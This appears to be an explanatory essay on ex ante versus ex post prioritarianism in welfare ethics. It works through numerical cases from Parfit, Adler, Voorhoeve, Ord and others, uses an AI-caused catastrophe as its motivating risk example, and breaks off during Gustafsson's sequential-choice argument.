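# Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism applied to catastrophic AI risk

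## Priority to the worse off, and how risk divides it

Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarianism judges policies by the total well-being they produce. Prioritarianism also adds up individual people's gains and losses, but it gives extra weight to those of people who are badly off.

When a policy carries risk, prioritarians disagree about what should determine the extra weight given to the worse off. Ex ante prioritarians look at each person's prospects at the time of the choice, while ex post prioritarians look at how each person would fare in each possible outcome. The two views can disagree about an improbable disaster that threatens people whose lives are otherwise going well. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be such a disaster for many of its victims.

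### Parfit's priority view

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of the view in *Equality and Priority* (1997): "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He begins with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a family has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's level of well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the other child's at 10 and 9. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is higher, at 34 rather than 30. A prioritarian may choose the city because the second child is much worse off, which gives more weight to the one unit that child would gain there. But she may also choose the suburb, since Parfit allows a large enough benefit to a better-off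 person to outweigh a small one to a worse-off person.

Parfit stipulates that each unit is an equal benefit, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains exactly as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. The units are therefore not units of money. Utilitarians also favour giving money to the poor, because a poor person usually gets more good out of it. Prioritarians go further and claim that a benefit of the same size, or even a somewhat smaller one, does more moral good when it goes to someone worse off.

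Egalitarians would often recommend the same policies, but for a different reason. An egalitarian in Parfit's sense thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. This implies that a natural disaster would be in one way a change for the better if it brought the better off down to everyone else's level and helped nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. He thinks it has great force but isn't decisive, and he quotes Larry Temkin, an egalitarian who accepts the implication and replies that equality is not all that matters.

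Prioritarians avoid the objection because their view does not rely on comparisons between people. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a badly off person's claim to priority comes from her own absolute level of well-being, and she would keep that claim if she were the only person in the world.

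### How steeply priority falls

Applying the view to policy requires numbers. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, the legal scholar Adler (2025) assigns each person a well-being level, a number for how well her whole life goes. An early death normally lowers this number because the person misses good years she would have had. Adler leaves open whether well-being consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods, but he assumes that levels, and differences between levels, can be compared between people. This assumption is an idealisation. Parfit also used numbers, but he thought that precise differences of this kind do not exist even in principle.

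A utilitarian adds up people's well-being levels. A prioritarian first applies a transformation function, g, to each level, then adds up the results. The function must be increasing, so that more well-being is always better, and strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Therefore, if a better-off person loses some well-being and a worse-off person gains the same amount, narrowing the gap between them, the prioritarian total rises while the utilitarian total stays the same.

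Many functions fit this description. Adler uses a family that bears the name of the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1.

Here w is the well-being level and γ (gamma) is the priority parameter, which sets how steeply priority falls as well-being rises. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to w, which is utilitarianism. The moral weight of one small extra unit of well-being is the slope of g at the recipient's level, which in this family is w^(−γ). The weights for people at levels 30 and 80 are as follows.

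| γ | g(w) | Weight at 30 | Weight at 80 | Weight at 30 ÷ weight at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 2√w | 0.183 | 0.112 | 1.63 |
| 1 | log w | 0.0333 | 0.0125 | 2.67 |
| 2 | −1/w | 0.00111 | 0.000156 | 7.11 |

Only the last column is morally meaningful, because the absolute size of the weights depends on the units in each row. With γ = 1, a small benefit to the person at 30 matters 2.67 times as much as the same benefit to the person at 80. With γ = 2, it matters about seven times as much.

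In Nagel's family example, the better choice depends on γ. With Parfit's figures, the suburb still scores higher under the logarithm, by 5.42 to 5.30, but the city scores slightly higher when γ = 2, by −0.1500 to −0.1511. As γ rises without limit, the rule approaches leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off person however much everyone else loses. Parfit's own view doesn't go that far, but it doesn't determine a value of γ, and Adler also leaves the degree of priority to further moral deliberation.

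The ratios also depend on where the scale of well-being has its zero. If the zero moved down by 20 units, the people at 30 and 80 would stand at 50 and 100, and the ratio for γ = 1 would drop from 2.67 to 2, although nothing about their lives had changed. Such a shift can change prioritarian comparisons, but not utilitarian ones within a fixed population. Adler responds that anyone who uses an Atkinson function must say openly how they chose the zero, since no natural one exists.

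### Outcomes, prospects and two formulas

The discussion so far has left out risk. Including it requires distinguishing outcomes from prospects. An outcome is one fully specified way things may turn out, including every person's well-being level. A policy leads to one of several possible outcomes, each with a probability. A person's prospect under a policy is the set of well-being levels she might end up at, with the probability of each. Her expected well-being is the average of those levels, weighted by their probabilities.

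Write π(x) for the probability of outcome x under some policy, and wᵢ(x) for the level of person i in that outcome. The symbol Σ means "add up", over outcomes where an x stands beside it and over people where an i does. Utilitarians score the policy by adding up well-being within each outcome and then averaging across outcomes:

Σₓ π(x) Σᵢ wᵢ(x)

Ex post prioritarians do the same with transformed well-being. They apply g to each person's level in each outcome, add across people, and then take the average across outcomes:

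Σₓ π(x) Σᵢ g(wᵢ(x))

Ex ante prioritarians take the average first. They work out each person's expected well-being, apply g to that one number, and then add across people:

Σᵢ g( Σₓ π(x) wᵢ(x) )

The two versions differ only in where they adjust for the worse off. As Gustafsson describes it in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, the ex post version adjusts final outcomes and the ex ante version adjusts each individual's expectation. (Adler also examines a third version, expected EDE prioritarianism, which replaces each outcome with the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and averages those levels.) The ex ante and ex post formulas agree if a policy has only one possible outcome. They also agree if g is a straight line, so utilitarians never have to choose between them.

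An invented case with one person and the square root as g shows how the two views can rank options differently. (The square root is the γ = ½ function from the table without its factor of 2, which does not affect any ranking.) A policymaker can give this person either a life at level 65 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of a life at level 100 and a life at level 36. The expected well-being of the gamble is 68.

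The ex post score of the gamble is the average of √100 and √36, which is 8. The certain life scores √65, or about 8.06, so the ex post prioritarian chooses it. The ex ante prioritarian scores the gamble at √68, or about 8.25, and so chooses the gamble. The ex post prioritarian would prefer any certain level above 64 to the gamble, and so would give up almost four units of the person's expected well-being to avoid the chance that she ends up at 36. With a concave g, the ex post score of a risky prospect is always lower than its ex ante score.

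The ex post prioritarian violated the principle of ex ante Pareto by rejecting the policy that gives the only person affected the better prospect. The ex ante prioritarian can end up preferring a policy whose every possible outcome is worse by her own ranking, which violates the principle of Dominance.

Adler and Sanchirico (2006) warn in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that "ex post" does not mean judging with hindsight. A policymaker who does not yet know what will happen can use either the ex ante or the ex post approach. Adler and Sanchirico suggest that "expected individual well-being" would be a better name for the ex ante approach, and "expected social welfare" for the ex post approach. In their example, Janet and John start out equally well off. One policy raises each of them by 400 units. A second policy raises one of them by 900 units and leaves the other unchanged, and each is equally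 likely to be the one who gains.

Suppose both people start at 100 and g is again the square root. The safe policy brings both to 500 and scores 44.7 on either method. Under the risky policy, one person always ends at 1,000 and the other at 100, so the ex post score is 41.6. But each person's expectation is 550, so the ex ante score is 46.9. The scores differ because neither person is badly off in expectation, although one of them is certain to end up badly off and the policymaker does not know which.

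### Priority is not caution

The ex post prioritarian takes 65 for certain because of a moral judgement, represented by the concavity of g, about how much a person's good should count. This resembles a cautious person turning down a bet, but her dislike of risk is a fact about what is good for her or what she wants.

Most people are risk-averse about money. Someone might prefer an income of $40,000 to an even chance of $20,000 or $70,000, although the gamble pays $45,000 on average. Suppose that her well-being would be 65 with $40,000, 50 with $20,000 and 76 with $70,000. The gamble then has an expected well-being of 63, so a utilitarian, who gives no priority to the worse off, would also recommend the safe income. The well-being numbers already reflect her risk aversion about money before we apply g.

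In the choice between 65 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 36, by contrast, the numbers are levels of well-being, and the gamble is the better prospect for the person. The ex post prioritarian still rejects it, for a reason that is easiest to see in a case without risk. Suppose the choice is between putting two people at 65 each and putting one at 100 and the other at 36. The square roots of their well-being levels add up to 16.12 for the equal pair and 16 for the unequal one, so ex ante and ex post prioritarians both choose the equal pair, even though its total well-being is six units lower. The ex post prioritarian handles the gamble in the same way, treating one person's two possible lives as if they were the lives of two people. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether she should.

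All this assumes that 68 expected units are better for the person than 65 certain ones. Adler derives this from what he calls the Bernoulli axiom, that a gamble on well-being is exactly as good for a person as having its average level for certain. He defends the axiom as a reasonable default and asks what could justify any particular degree of caution about well-being itself, once the numbers reflect her caution about money, health and the rest. This challenges opponents more than it proves the axiom. Someone who rejects the axiom can say that the safe life is better for the person, and an ex ante prioritarian who measured prospects that way might then choose it too.

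The word "utility" causes a related confusion. Economists often use it for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale built from rankings of gambles so that the better gamble always has the higher average. Some prioritarians apply their weights to that scale, and others apply them to well-being as a quantity in its own right. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that these are two entirely distinct theories, with different arguments for and against each. If the Bernoulli axiom holds, the two scales coincide, and the same well-being numbers can be used both to compare lives and to evaluate risks.

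### The case of an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by advanced AI that kills most or all of the people alive. Many of those people are poor or ill, and both versions of prioritarianism would give their interests extra weight whatever AI does. The hard case concerns the others, whose lives as a whole will go well if no catastrophe comes.

Suppose someone's life will reach level 80 without a catastrophe but only 30 if one cuts it short, and that the probability of catastrophe is one in ten, an illustrative figure. Her expected well-being is then 75. An ex ante prioritarian considers her fortunate on that basis and gives a small improvement in her prospects the modest weight that belongs near the top of the scale. This prioritarian may well think that the same effort would do more good for someone certain to have a life at 30. An ex post prioritarian instead assesses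 her well-being in each outcome. She is well off in the nine cases out of ten in which she lives on and badly off in the tenth, where preventing the catastrophe would raise her from 30 to 80.

The person and her risk are the same on both accounts. Prioritarians have to decide whether the weight they give to protecting her should depend on the good life she expects or the early death she might suffer.

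## The case for giving priority by outcomes

Ex post prioritarians answer that the weight should depend on the early death she might suffer. She will have a life at 80 or a life at 30, but not one at 75, so ex post prioritarians see no reason to base her priority on 75.

According to the short history in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argued for this view in 2002, and Adler and Sanchirico did so in 2006. Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug defended it in 2019. The economist Marc Fleurbaey also begins from outcomes, but the rule he developed in 2010 is expected EDE prioritarianism. The fullest recent defence is in Adler's 2025 book and is based on a conflict between Dominance and ex ante Pareto.

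### Lillian and Maya

Adler imagines two people, Lillian and Maya, and a policy with two equally likely results. Either Lillian ends up at 70 and Maya at 30, or the reverse. The alternative puts both slightly below 50 for certain. The table below uses 49 for that level.

| Policy | Person | First outcome (½) | Second outcome (½) | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Lillian | 70 | 30 | 50 |
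| Gamble | Maya | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Equal policy | Lillian | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Equal policy | Maya | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Under the strong ex ante Pareto principle, a policy is better than another if it gives each person at least as much expected well-being and gives someone more. The gamble is therefore better, because it gives both people an expected well-being of 50 rather than 49.

By Dominance, the equal policy is better than the gamble, at least for a prioritarian. With the square root as g, an outcome with one person at 70 and the other at 30 scores 13.84, whichever person gets the 70, and an outcome with both at 49 scores 14. Dominance therefore applies, because every possible outcome of the equal policy is better than every possible outcome of the gamble.

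No rule can rank each policy above the other, so no prioritarian rule can satisfy both principles. This conflict does not depend on using the square root. If g is strictly concave, two people at 50 score higher than one at 70 and one at 30, so both can lose a little and the equal outcome still ranks higher. The steeper the fall in priority, the more they can lose, from up to about 2.1 units each when γ = ½ to 4.2 under the logarithm and 8 when γ = 2.

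Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they rank outcomes by total well-being. A total of 100 beats a total of 98, so Dominance and ex ante Pareto both favour the gamble. But utilitarians must also be indifferent between one person having 70 and the other 30, and both having 50. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, it is an improvement to move a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Adler points out that the conflict arises for any view that includes this principle and still counts the transfer as an improvement when a little well-being is lost. Egalitarians therefore face it too.

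Adler compares the rules on three further axioms. Expected-value ranking requires that outcomes can be scored so that policies rank by their average score. Decomposability requires that two policies be equally good if each person faces the same prospect under both. Policy Separability requires that the ranking of policies not depend on the prospects of people the choice does not affect.

| Rule | Expected-value ranking | Dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Decomposability | Policy Separability |
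|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected EDE prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Only if everyone fares alike in each outcome | No | No |

The ex ante prioritarian chooses the gamble for Lillian and Maya, and the other two prioritarians choose the equal policy.

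### The fully informed adviser

Adler accepts expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and that alone would lead him to reject the ex ante formula. But he relies little on the theory because it has serious critics. Dominance is a much weaker requirement, and he thinks consequentialists, who judge choices by how good their consequences are, cannot reasonably reject it.

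A consequentialist policymaker who knows exactly what two policies would lead to picks the one with the better outcome. Now suppose she does not know the details but does know that the first policy's outcome will be better, whatever the two outcomes turn out to be. On Adler's view, it would be arbitrary for her not to pick the first policy. She would use the details only to find out which outcome is better, and she already knows that.

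He supports this with a maxim that Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defended in 2013: you should do what you know your fully informed adviser would recommend. The adviser shares the policymaker's ranking of outcomes but also knows what each policy would lead to. In the case of Lillian and Maya, a prioritarian's adviser would recommend the equal policy whether Lillian or Maya was going to get the 70. The policymaker can work this out in advance, so if she still picks the gamble, she acts against advice she knows she would receive.

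The maxim doesn't apply when the advice would depend on the facts, as it usually does with precautions against a catastrophe. An adviser would urge a costly precaution if they knew that advanced AI would cause a disaster, and would call it a waste if they knew that it wouldn't. The argument counts against the ex ante formula as a general rule, and so affects how a prioritarian should value the precaution, but it doesn't directly support protecting anyone from AI.

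Expected EDE prioritarianism also satisfies Dominance, so Adler needs a separate argument against it. One of his examples has two equally likely states and uses the square root for g. The choice between two policies affects Charles and Deb but not Ernie.

| Person | Policy A, first state | Policy A, second state | Policy B, first state | Policy B, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
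| Deb | 10 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

In Adler's example, Ernie's well-being depends on the state but not on the policy. If it is 12 in the first state and 100 in the second, the expected EDE prioritarian prefers policy A, which has an expected EDE of 15.53 against 15.51 for policy B. If it is 5 and 6 instead, she prefers policy B, by 5.27 to 5.26. An adviser who knew the true state would never change the recommendation because of Ernie, since the prioritarian ranking of outcomes does not depend on the well-being of unaffected people. Adler concludes that the expected EDE prioritarian holds a pair of rankings that she knows her adviser would reject.

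The appeal to a fully informed adviser is weaker here than in the case of Lillian and Maya. The policymaker doesn't know which policy the adviser would recommend. She knows only that the adviser would not share both of her rankings, and the same is true of many sensible choices under uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has three drugs. One is certain to bring partial relief. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and one would kill her, but he can't tell which. He is right to rank partial relief above each of the others, even though he knows that a fully informed adviser would rank the cure first. An expected EDE prioritarian can defend her rankings in the same way.

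She still has to explain why Ernie's fate should settle a question between Charles and Deb. Her method is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires information about everyone, including past generations whom no policy can affect.

### Unanimity that depends on ignorance

Rejecting ex ante Pareto seems a serious drawback. Almost everyone accepts the corresponding principle for outcomes, which says that one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Ex ante Pareto seems to apply the same idea to policies, since the policy it favours gives no one lower expected well-being than the alternative.

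Adler thinks the resemblance is an illusion. The principle for outcomes applies when nobody loses. In the case of Lillian and Maya, one of them is certain to lose from the gamble, ending up at 30 when she could have had 49, but the policymaker doesn't know which one. Ex ante Pareto goes beyond the principle for outcomes only when the policymaker is uncertain how people will fare, so Adler calls it "infected by uncertainty".

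He makes the same point with three people. Under one policy, Ariella, Brianna and Caleb are all at 50. Under another, one of them gets 70, one gets 50 and one gets 30, and each person has a one-in-three chance of each level. Everyone's expected level is 50 under both policies, so ex ante Pareto treats the policies as equally good. But a prioritarian who knew that Caleb would get 30 would reject the second policy, because his loss of 20 would matter more than the equal gain of the person at 70. She would reject it for the same reason if the loser were Ariella or Brianna, so it is hard to see why she should accept it just because she doesn't know which of them will lose.

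Voorhoeve puts the reply in terms of conflicting interests in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's earlier book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*. Two people may both favour a risky policy beforehand, but only because neither knows who will lose. With full information they would disagree, and a prioritarian should resolve this in favour of the person who would be worse off. This seems a good answer wherever one person's gain comes with another's loss. Adler acknowledges, though, that his rejection of ex ante Pareto is probably a minority view among theorists in his field.

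His argument is weaker when everyone fares equally well, because then no outcome has both winners and losers. Adler replies that ex ante Pareto can still favour a policy that will almost certainly make everyone worse off. Suppose one policy puts everyone at 50 for certain. Another gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a very high level of well-being for everyone and otherwise leaves everyone at 10. Ex ante Pareto favours the second policy if that very high level exceeds 40,010.

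This example may have more to do with tiny chances of huge prizes than with ex ante Pareto. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root function also accepts the gamble once the prize reaches about 15.3 million. Ex post prioritarians reject the gamble at every prize size only if they use a steeper function, such as the one for γ = 2.

### When only one person has anything at stake

Voorhoeve accepts much of the argument so far but objects to what ex post prioritarians say when a choice affects only one person. In his example, Bob will be at 0.8 whatever happens. Arthur can have 0.8 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of rising to 1 and of losing less than 0.2. Any such gamble gives Arthur higher expected well-being. But if the possible loss is 0.19 and g is the square root, the ex post prioritarian refuses the gamble on his behalf.

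The verdict is hard to reconcile with the idea of fairness from which Adler derives prioritarianism in his earlier book. On that idea, each person has a claim to whatever would make her better off, and her claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is. Bob has no claim in this example because he has nothing to gain or lose. Arthur's claim seems to favour the gamble, which is the better prospect for him.

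Neither of the arguments against ex ante Pareto helps here. A fully informed adviser would recommend the gamble if Arthur were going to win and the certain option if he were going to lose, so the policymaker cannot know what the advice would be. There is no hidden conflict between people either. Voorhoeve concludes that someone who begins from individual claims should accept ex ante Pareto when nobody's interests conflict. (He and Michael Otsuka have built a wider objection to prioritarianism on the difference between choices for one person and choices between people.)

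This compromise is attractive, but the case of Lillian and Maya reveals a problem with it. In the gamble, each of them has equal chances of 70 and 30. If we change only Lillian's prospect, to 49 for certain, her expected well-being falls and no one else is affected, so the compromise implies that the change is for the worse. Making the same change for Maya is then also for the worse. But the result is the equal policy, which Dominance ranks above the gamble, so two changes for the worse have apparently produced an improvement.

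Someone who wants to keep both Dominance and the compromise could say that the ranking of two policies depends on which other policies are available. That is not absurd for a theory of claims, since the available options affect whose claims conflict. But anyone who accepts Dominance and wants one consistent ranking must sometimes reject the prospect that is better for the only person affected. The ex post prioritarian can therefore say that her verdict about Arthur follows from principles with independent support, though she still can't say much to Arthur if he asks for whose sake she turned down the gamble.

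### Five axioms that lead to the ex post rule

A theorem published in 2025 makes that support precise. Adler and colleagues consider a fixed population of at least three people and a fixed set of possible states of the world, each with a known probability. They prove that a complete and consistent ranking of policies satisfies the following five axioms if and only if it is ex post prioritarian:

- If no risk is involved, making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
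- Small changes in people's well-being do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- Policies rank by the expected value of some measure of how good each outcome is for society.
- People who face the same risk under two policies make no difference to how those policies compare.
- If no risk is involved, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement.

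Adler and colleagues know of no earlier characterisation of the view in this form. The proof begins with cases without risk, where the independence of unaffected people requires outcomes to be ranked by a sum of transformed well-being levels, Σᵢ g(wᵢ). The expected-value axiom then implies that policies rank by the average of some increasing function of that sum, written ψ(Σᵢ g(wᵢ)). This still allows expected EDE prioritarianism, in which ψ is curved. But independence must also hold when there is risk, and Adler and colleagues show that it does only if ψ is a straight line. A straight line does not affect the ranking, so policies rank by the average of Σᵢ g(wᵢ). The last axiom makes g strictly concave. Equal treatment of different people follows from the other assumptions, so it does not have to be assumed separately.

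Each rival view violates a different axiom. Utilitarians reject the axiom about moving well-being to the worse off, expected EDE prioritarians reject independence, and ex ante prioritarians reject expected-value ranking. Adler and colleagues defend independence by arguing that if archaeologists discovered that Cleopatra had led a miserable life because of illness, this should not change which policy is best today. They admit that the axiom can be disputed.

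The expected-value axiom is more controversial. In his book, Adler argued from Dominance to avoid relying on expected utility theory. But Dominance is not enough to prove the theorem. Adler and colleagues describe a family of rules that add up transformed well-being in each state but distort the probabilities, for example by giving unlikely states more weight than their probabilities. These rules satisfy the other four axioms and a statewise version of Dominance, on which a policy is better if its outcome is better in every state. A critic of expected utility theory could therefore accept most of the case for judging by outcomes without accepting the ex post formula.

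Under the ex post formula, a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million gets one millionth of the weight it would have if it were certain. Adler and colleagues contrast this with a view they call ex post sufficientarianism, which sets a threshold for having enough and gives absolute priority to people who may fall below it, so that even a very small chance of ending up below the threshold takes precedence over any benefit to people above it. Ex post prioritarians give the victims of a possible catastrophe extra weight, but not absolute priority.

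### What the numbers measure

Another objection is that ex post prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism only if some fact settles which numbers correctly measure well-being. Suppose g is the square root and someone replaces every level of well-being with its square root, so that 36 becomes 6, 64 becomes 8 and 100 becomes 10. A utilitarian who treats the new numbers as the true amounts of well-being will rank every policy exactly as the ex post prioritarian does. They disagree only about how large the benefits are. The prioritarian thinks that going from 36 to 64 is a smaller benefit than going from 64 to 100, while the utilitarian thinks the two benefits are equal.

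Ex ante prioritarianism avoids this particular problem. Its formula is not the average of any score for outcomes, so relabelling well-being cannot turn it into utilitarianism.

The philosopher David McCarthy doubts that prioritarians have explained what determines the size of a unit of well-being, or why anyone should trust intuitions about how to distribute such units. One solution is the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, which is built from rankings of gambles. But Greaves argues that the intuition behind prioritarianism does not support applying extra weights to that scale.

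McCarthy responds by defining prioritarianism in terms of risk. On his definition, if each outcome would leave everyone equally well off, a guaranteed middle level of well-being is better overall than a gamble that is exactly as good for each person. The view then departs by definition from what is good for individuals, which makes it harder to answer the objection about Arthur by calling that departure a side effect.

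Adler answers the doubt about measurement by appealing to differences in well-being. People can judge, without imagining any gamble, that relieving one person's lifelong severe pain would benefit her more than relieving another person's occasional headaches would benefit him. If there are enough of these judgements and they are consistent, they determine which steps in well-being are equal and so which labels are correct.

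The answer gives g a meaning only as precise as the comparisons allow. If Parfit was right that such comparisons can only be rough, there is no exact fact about how far an ex post prioritarian departs from utilitarianism, and a value of γ such as 1 or 2 is more precise than the theory can be.

### Ord's counterexample

In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord published a case that seems especially awkward for ex post prioritarians. In it, one policy's result depends on a fair coin, and the other's is certain. Ex post prioritarians reject the risky policy, even though it is better for everyone in expectation and perfectly equal.

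| Policy | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | First | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Shared gamble | Second | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Certain policy | First | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Certain policy | Second | 49 | 49 | 49 |

If g is the square root function, the shared gamble scores 12 ex post and the certain policy scores 13. The ex post prioritarian therefore chooses a policy that is worse for both people in expectation and certain to leave them unequal. She does so because she treats gaps between one person's possible lives like gaps between people, and the gap between 4 and 100 is much wider than the one between 36 and 49.

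Adler and Holtug replied in 2019 that prioritarians do not regard inequality as bad in itself, so it is unclear why the case should trouble them more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. This is partly right, but Ord had observed that many people became prioritarians because they already favoured more equal distributions and wanted to avoid the Levelling Down Objection. They have reason to be troubled by a version of prioritarianism that can favour inequality when it makes everyone's prospects worse.

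Prioritarians who judge by outcomes could use expected EDE prioritarianism, which gives the shared gamble a score of 52 and the certain policy 42.25. It keeps the same ranking of outcomes and still ranks policies by an expected value. Ord's case is therefore not an objection to all such prioritarians.

Suppose instead that the coin determined which of the two people gets 100 and which gets 4. Each person would face the same prospect as in the shared gamble, so Decomposability implies that the two gambles are equally good. But the prioritarian score would be 12 however the coin landed, which is lower than the certain policy's 13. By Dominance, the certain policy is better than the new gamble, and therefore also better than the shared one. A prioritarian who uses the square root and accepts Dominance can resist Ord's conclusion only by giving up Decomposability. She then has to hold that it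 matters whether people's risks coincide, even when no individual's prospect changes.

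## The case for giving priority by prospects

Ex ante prioritarians keep Decomposability and give up Dominance. On their view, a policy's value depends only on the prospects it gives individuals, so it cannot matter whether people's risks coincide. In Ord's case they choose the shared gamble, which scores 14.42 against the alternative's 13, because it gives both people better prospects.

### What is better for each person

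Ex ante prioritarians' main argument is that their view satisfies ex ante Pareto, which means they never turn down a policy that offers everyone a better prospect than the alternative.

The principle is most persuasive in cases such as Voorhoeve's, where only Arthur has anything at stake, so he bears the possible loss from a gamble and would also receive the possible gain. The ex ante formula ranks policies in such a case by his expected well-being, because applying g to one person's expected well-being doesn't change the order. The function g changes the ranking only when one person's prospects improve at the expense of another's. So an ex ante prioritarian can let someone risk great suffering for a good enough chance of great happiness, and still object to making one person suffer so that another can be happy.

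This assumes that expected well-being correctly measures how good a prospect is for someone. McCarthy (2006), in *Utilitarianism and prioritarianism I*, argues that it does, because platitudes about utilitarianism and prioritarianism settle how to measure what is good for a person. McCarthy (2008), in the sequel *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*, calls ex ante prioritarianism defensible but argues that the ex post version has an implication so implausible that it is not a serious rival to utilitarianism.

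But McCarthy adds that the motivation for the ex ante version is very different from the usual reasons for giving priority to the worse off. In Parfit's mountain analogy, for example, a person who is high up finds it hard to breathe, whatever her chances were of ending up there. An ex ante prioritarian needs another explanation of why a poor prospect gives a person a claim even if her life then goes well. McCarthy has also argued that the priority view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds, so his support for the ex ante version is limited.

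Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, denies that a policymaker must follow people's own rational judgements about risks to themselves. People who gamble for themselves can take responsibility for losing, he argues, but good people find it harder to live with having gambled and lost on someone else's behalf. A policymaker may therefore be more careful for others than for themselves. This point about responsibility is sensible, but it does not fully support ex post prioritarianism, because Bovens says only that the extra caution is permissible, whereas under the ex post formula the policymaker must refuse Arthur's gamble.

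### A fair chance

Ex ante prioritarians can also explain why people draw lots. The economist Peter Diamond made this point in 1967, and Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* illustrates it with a kidney transplant. Annabelle and Beatrice will both die without a new kidney, the hospital has only one, and there is no morally relevant difference between them. The hospital can give the kidney to Annabelle outright or toss a fair coin. One patient lives and one dies either way, so ex post prioritarians consider the two options equally good.

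Stefánsson thinks tossing the coin is better, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. The ex ante formula also ranks the coin toss higher. If the patient who gets the kidney has a lifetime well-being of 80 and the other has 30, the toss gives each an expected well-being of 55. With the natural logarithm as g, the toss scores 8.01 and giving the kidney to Annabelle scores 7.78.

Stefánsson supports this verdict with a principle about chances of survival. Suppose Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a 66.7% chance, but they are otherwise alike. If we can raise only one person's chance by ten percentage points, Stefánsson says we should help Ahmed. His argument parallels Adler's appeal to claims. If being worse off strengthens a person's claim to a benefit, he finds it just as plausible that a lower chance of survival strengthens a person's claim to an improvement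 in that chance.

The parallel is inexact because someone at 30 has a worse life than someone at 80, while someone who had a poor chance of survival and lived may have lost nothing. Stefánsson also limits his principle to chances of survival. He neither endorses nor rejects the corresponding principle for expected well-being, which ex ante prioritarians need.

Bovens compares Diamond's two options with two others. In all four, two people have an average expected well-being of 0.5, and a fair coin settles any uncertainty. The scores below use the square root as g.

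| Prospect | First person | Second person | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distribution | 0.5 for certain | 0.5 for certain | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Lucky state | 1 on heads, 0 on tails | 1 on heads, 0 on tails | 1 | 1.41 |
| Fair lottery | 1 on heads, 0 on tails | 0 on heads, 1 on tails | 1 | 1.41 |
| Favoured person | 1 for certain | 0 for certain | 1 | 1 |

Chew and Sagi, whose work Bovens discusses, rank the four in the order of the table. They imagine a mother whose first choice is to give her two children equal shares. If she can't, she would rather they did equally well than risk envy between them, and her last choice is to favour one child for certain. Neither prioritarian formula yields this ranking. The ex ante formula explains why a lottery is better than favouritism, but not why equal shares are better than a lottery. The ex post formula explains why equal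 shares are best, but treats the lottery and favouritism as equally good. Diamond's example therefore shows that the ex post view is missing something, but not that the ex ante view is complete.

### Why its holders give up Dominance

Preferring the coin to favouring Annabelle violates Dominance if the lottery leaves the recipient slightly worse off. Otherwise there is no violation, because the possible outcomes are equally good. Suppose organising the lottery delays the transplant, so that the recipient's level is 70 instead of 80. Both possible outcomes of the lottery are then worse, by the ex ante prioritarian's own ranking, than the outcome of giving Annabelle the kidney at once. Yet with the logarithm she still prefers the lottery, by 7.82 to 7.78. She would prefer giving Annabelle the kidney at once only if the lottery reduced the recipient's level to below about 68.

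Her defence is that Dominance ignores the chances people had, because it looks only at their final levels of well-being. If the hospital favours Annabelle, Beatrice's complaint is that she never had a chance, not that she ends up at 30, since somebody must. Adler's fully informed adviser would never recommend a lottery, because an adviser who already knew the winner would see no chances left to share out. Someone who thinks that chances matter can therefore reject that adviser's authority. Stefánsson adds that a version of Dominance that compares policies state by state stops a policymaker from properly respecting people's preferences.

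Defenders of Dominance can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. "Beatrice dies after losing a fair lottery" may be a better outcome than "Beatrice dies because the hospital passed her over". If so, the lottery has better outcomes as long as its other disadvantages are small, and choosing it does not violate Dominance. The prioritarian would then have to treat fairness either as part of Beatrice's well-being or as a separate value alongside priority to the worse off. But an ex post prioritarian could do the same, so Diamond's example would no longer favour the ex ante formula. This seems the best answer to the argument from fair chances. It does not affect the argument about Arthur, which involves no unfairness between people.

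### Choices made in sequence

Gustafsson directs his objection at ex ante Pareto itself. He argues that an ex ante prioritarian can end up making everyone's prospects worse through a series of choices.

Gustafsson states his example in algebra, but the numbers from the case of Lillian and Maya fit it. A policymaker chooses after a fair coin lands. Whether it lands heads or tails, she can put both people at 49. If it lands heads, she can instead put Lillian at 70 and Maya at 30; if it lands tails, she can do the reverse.

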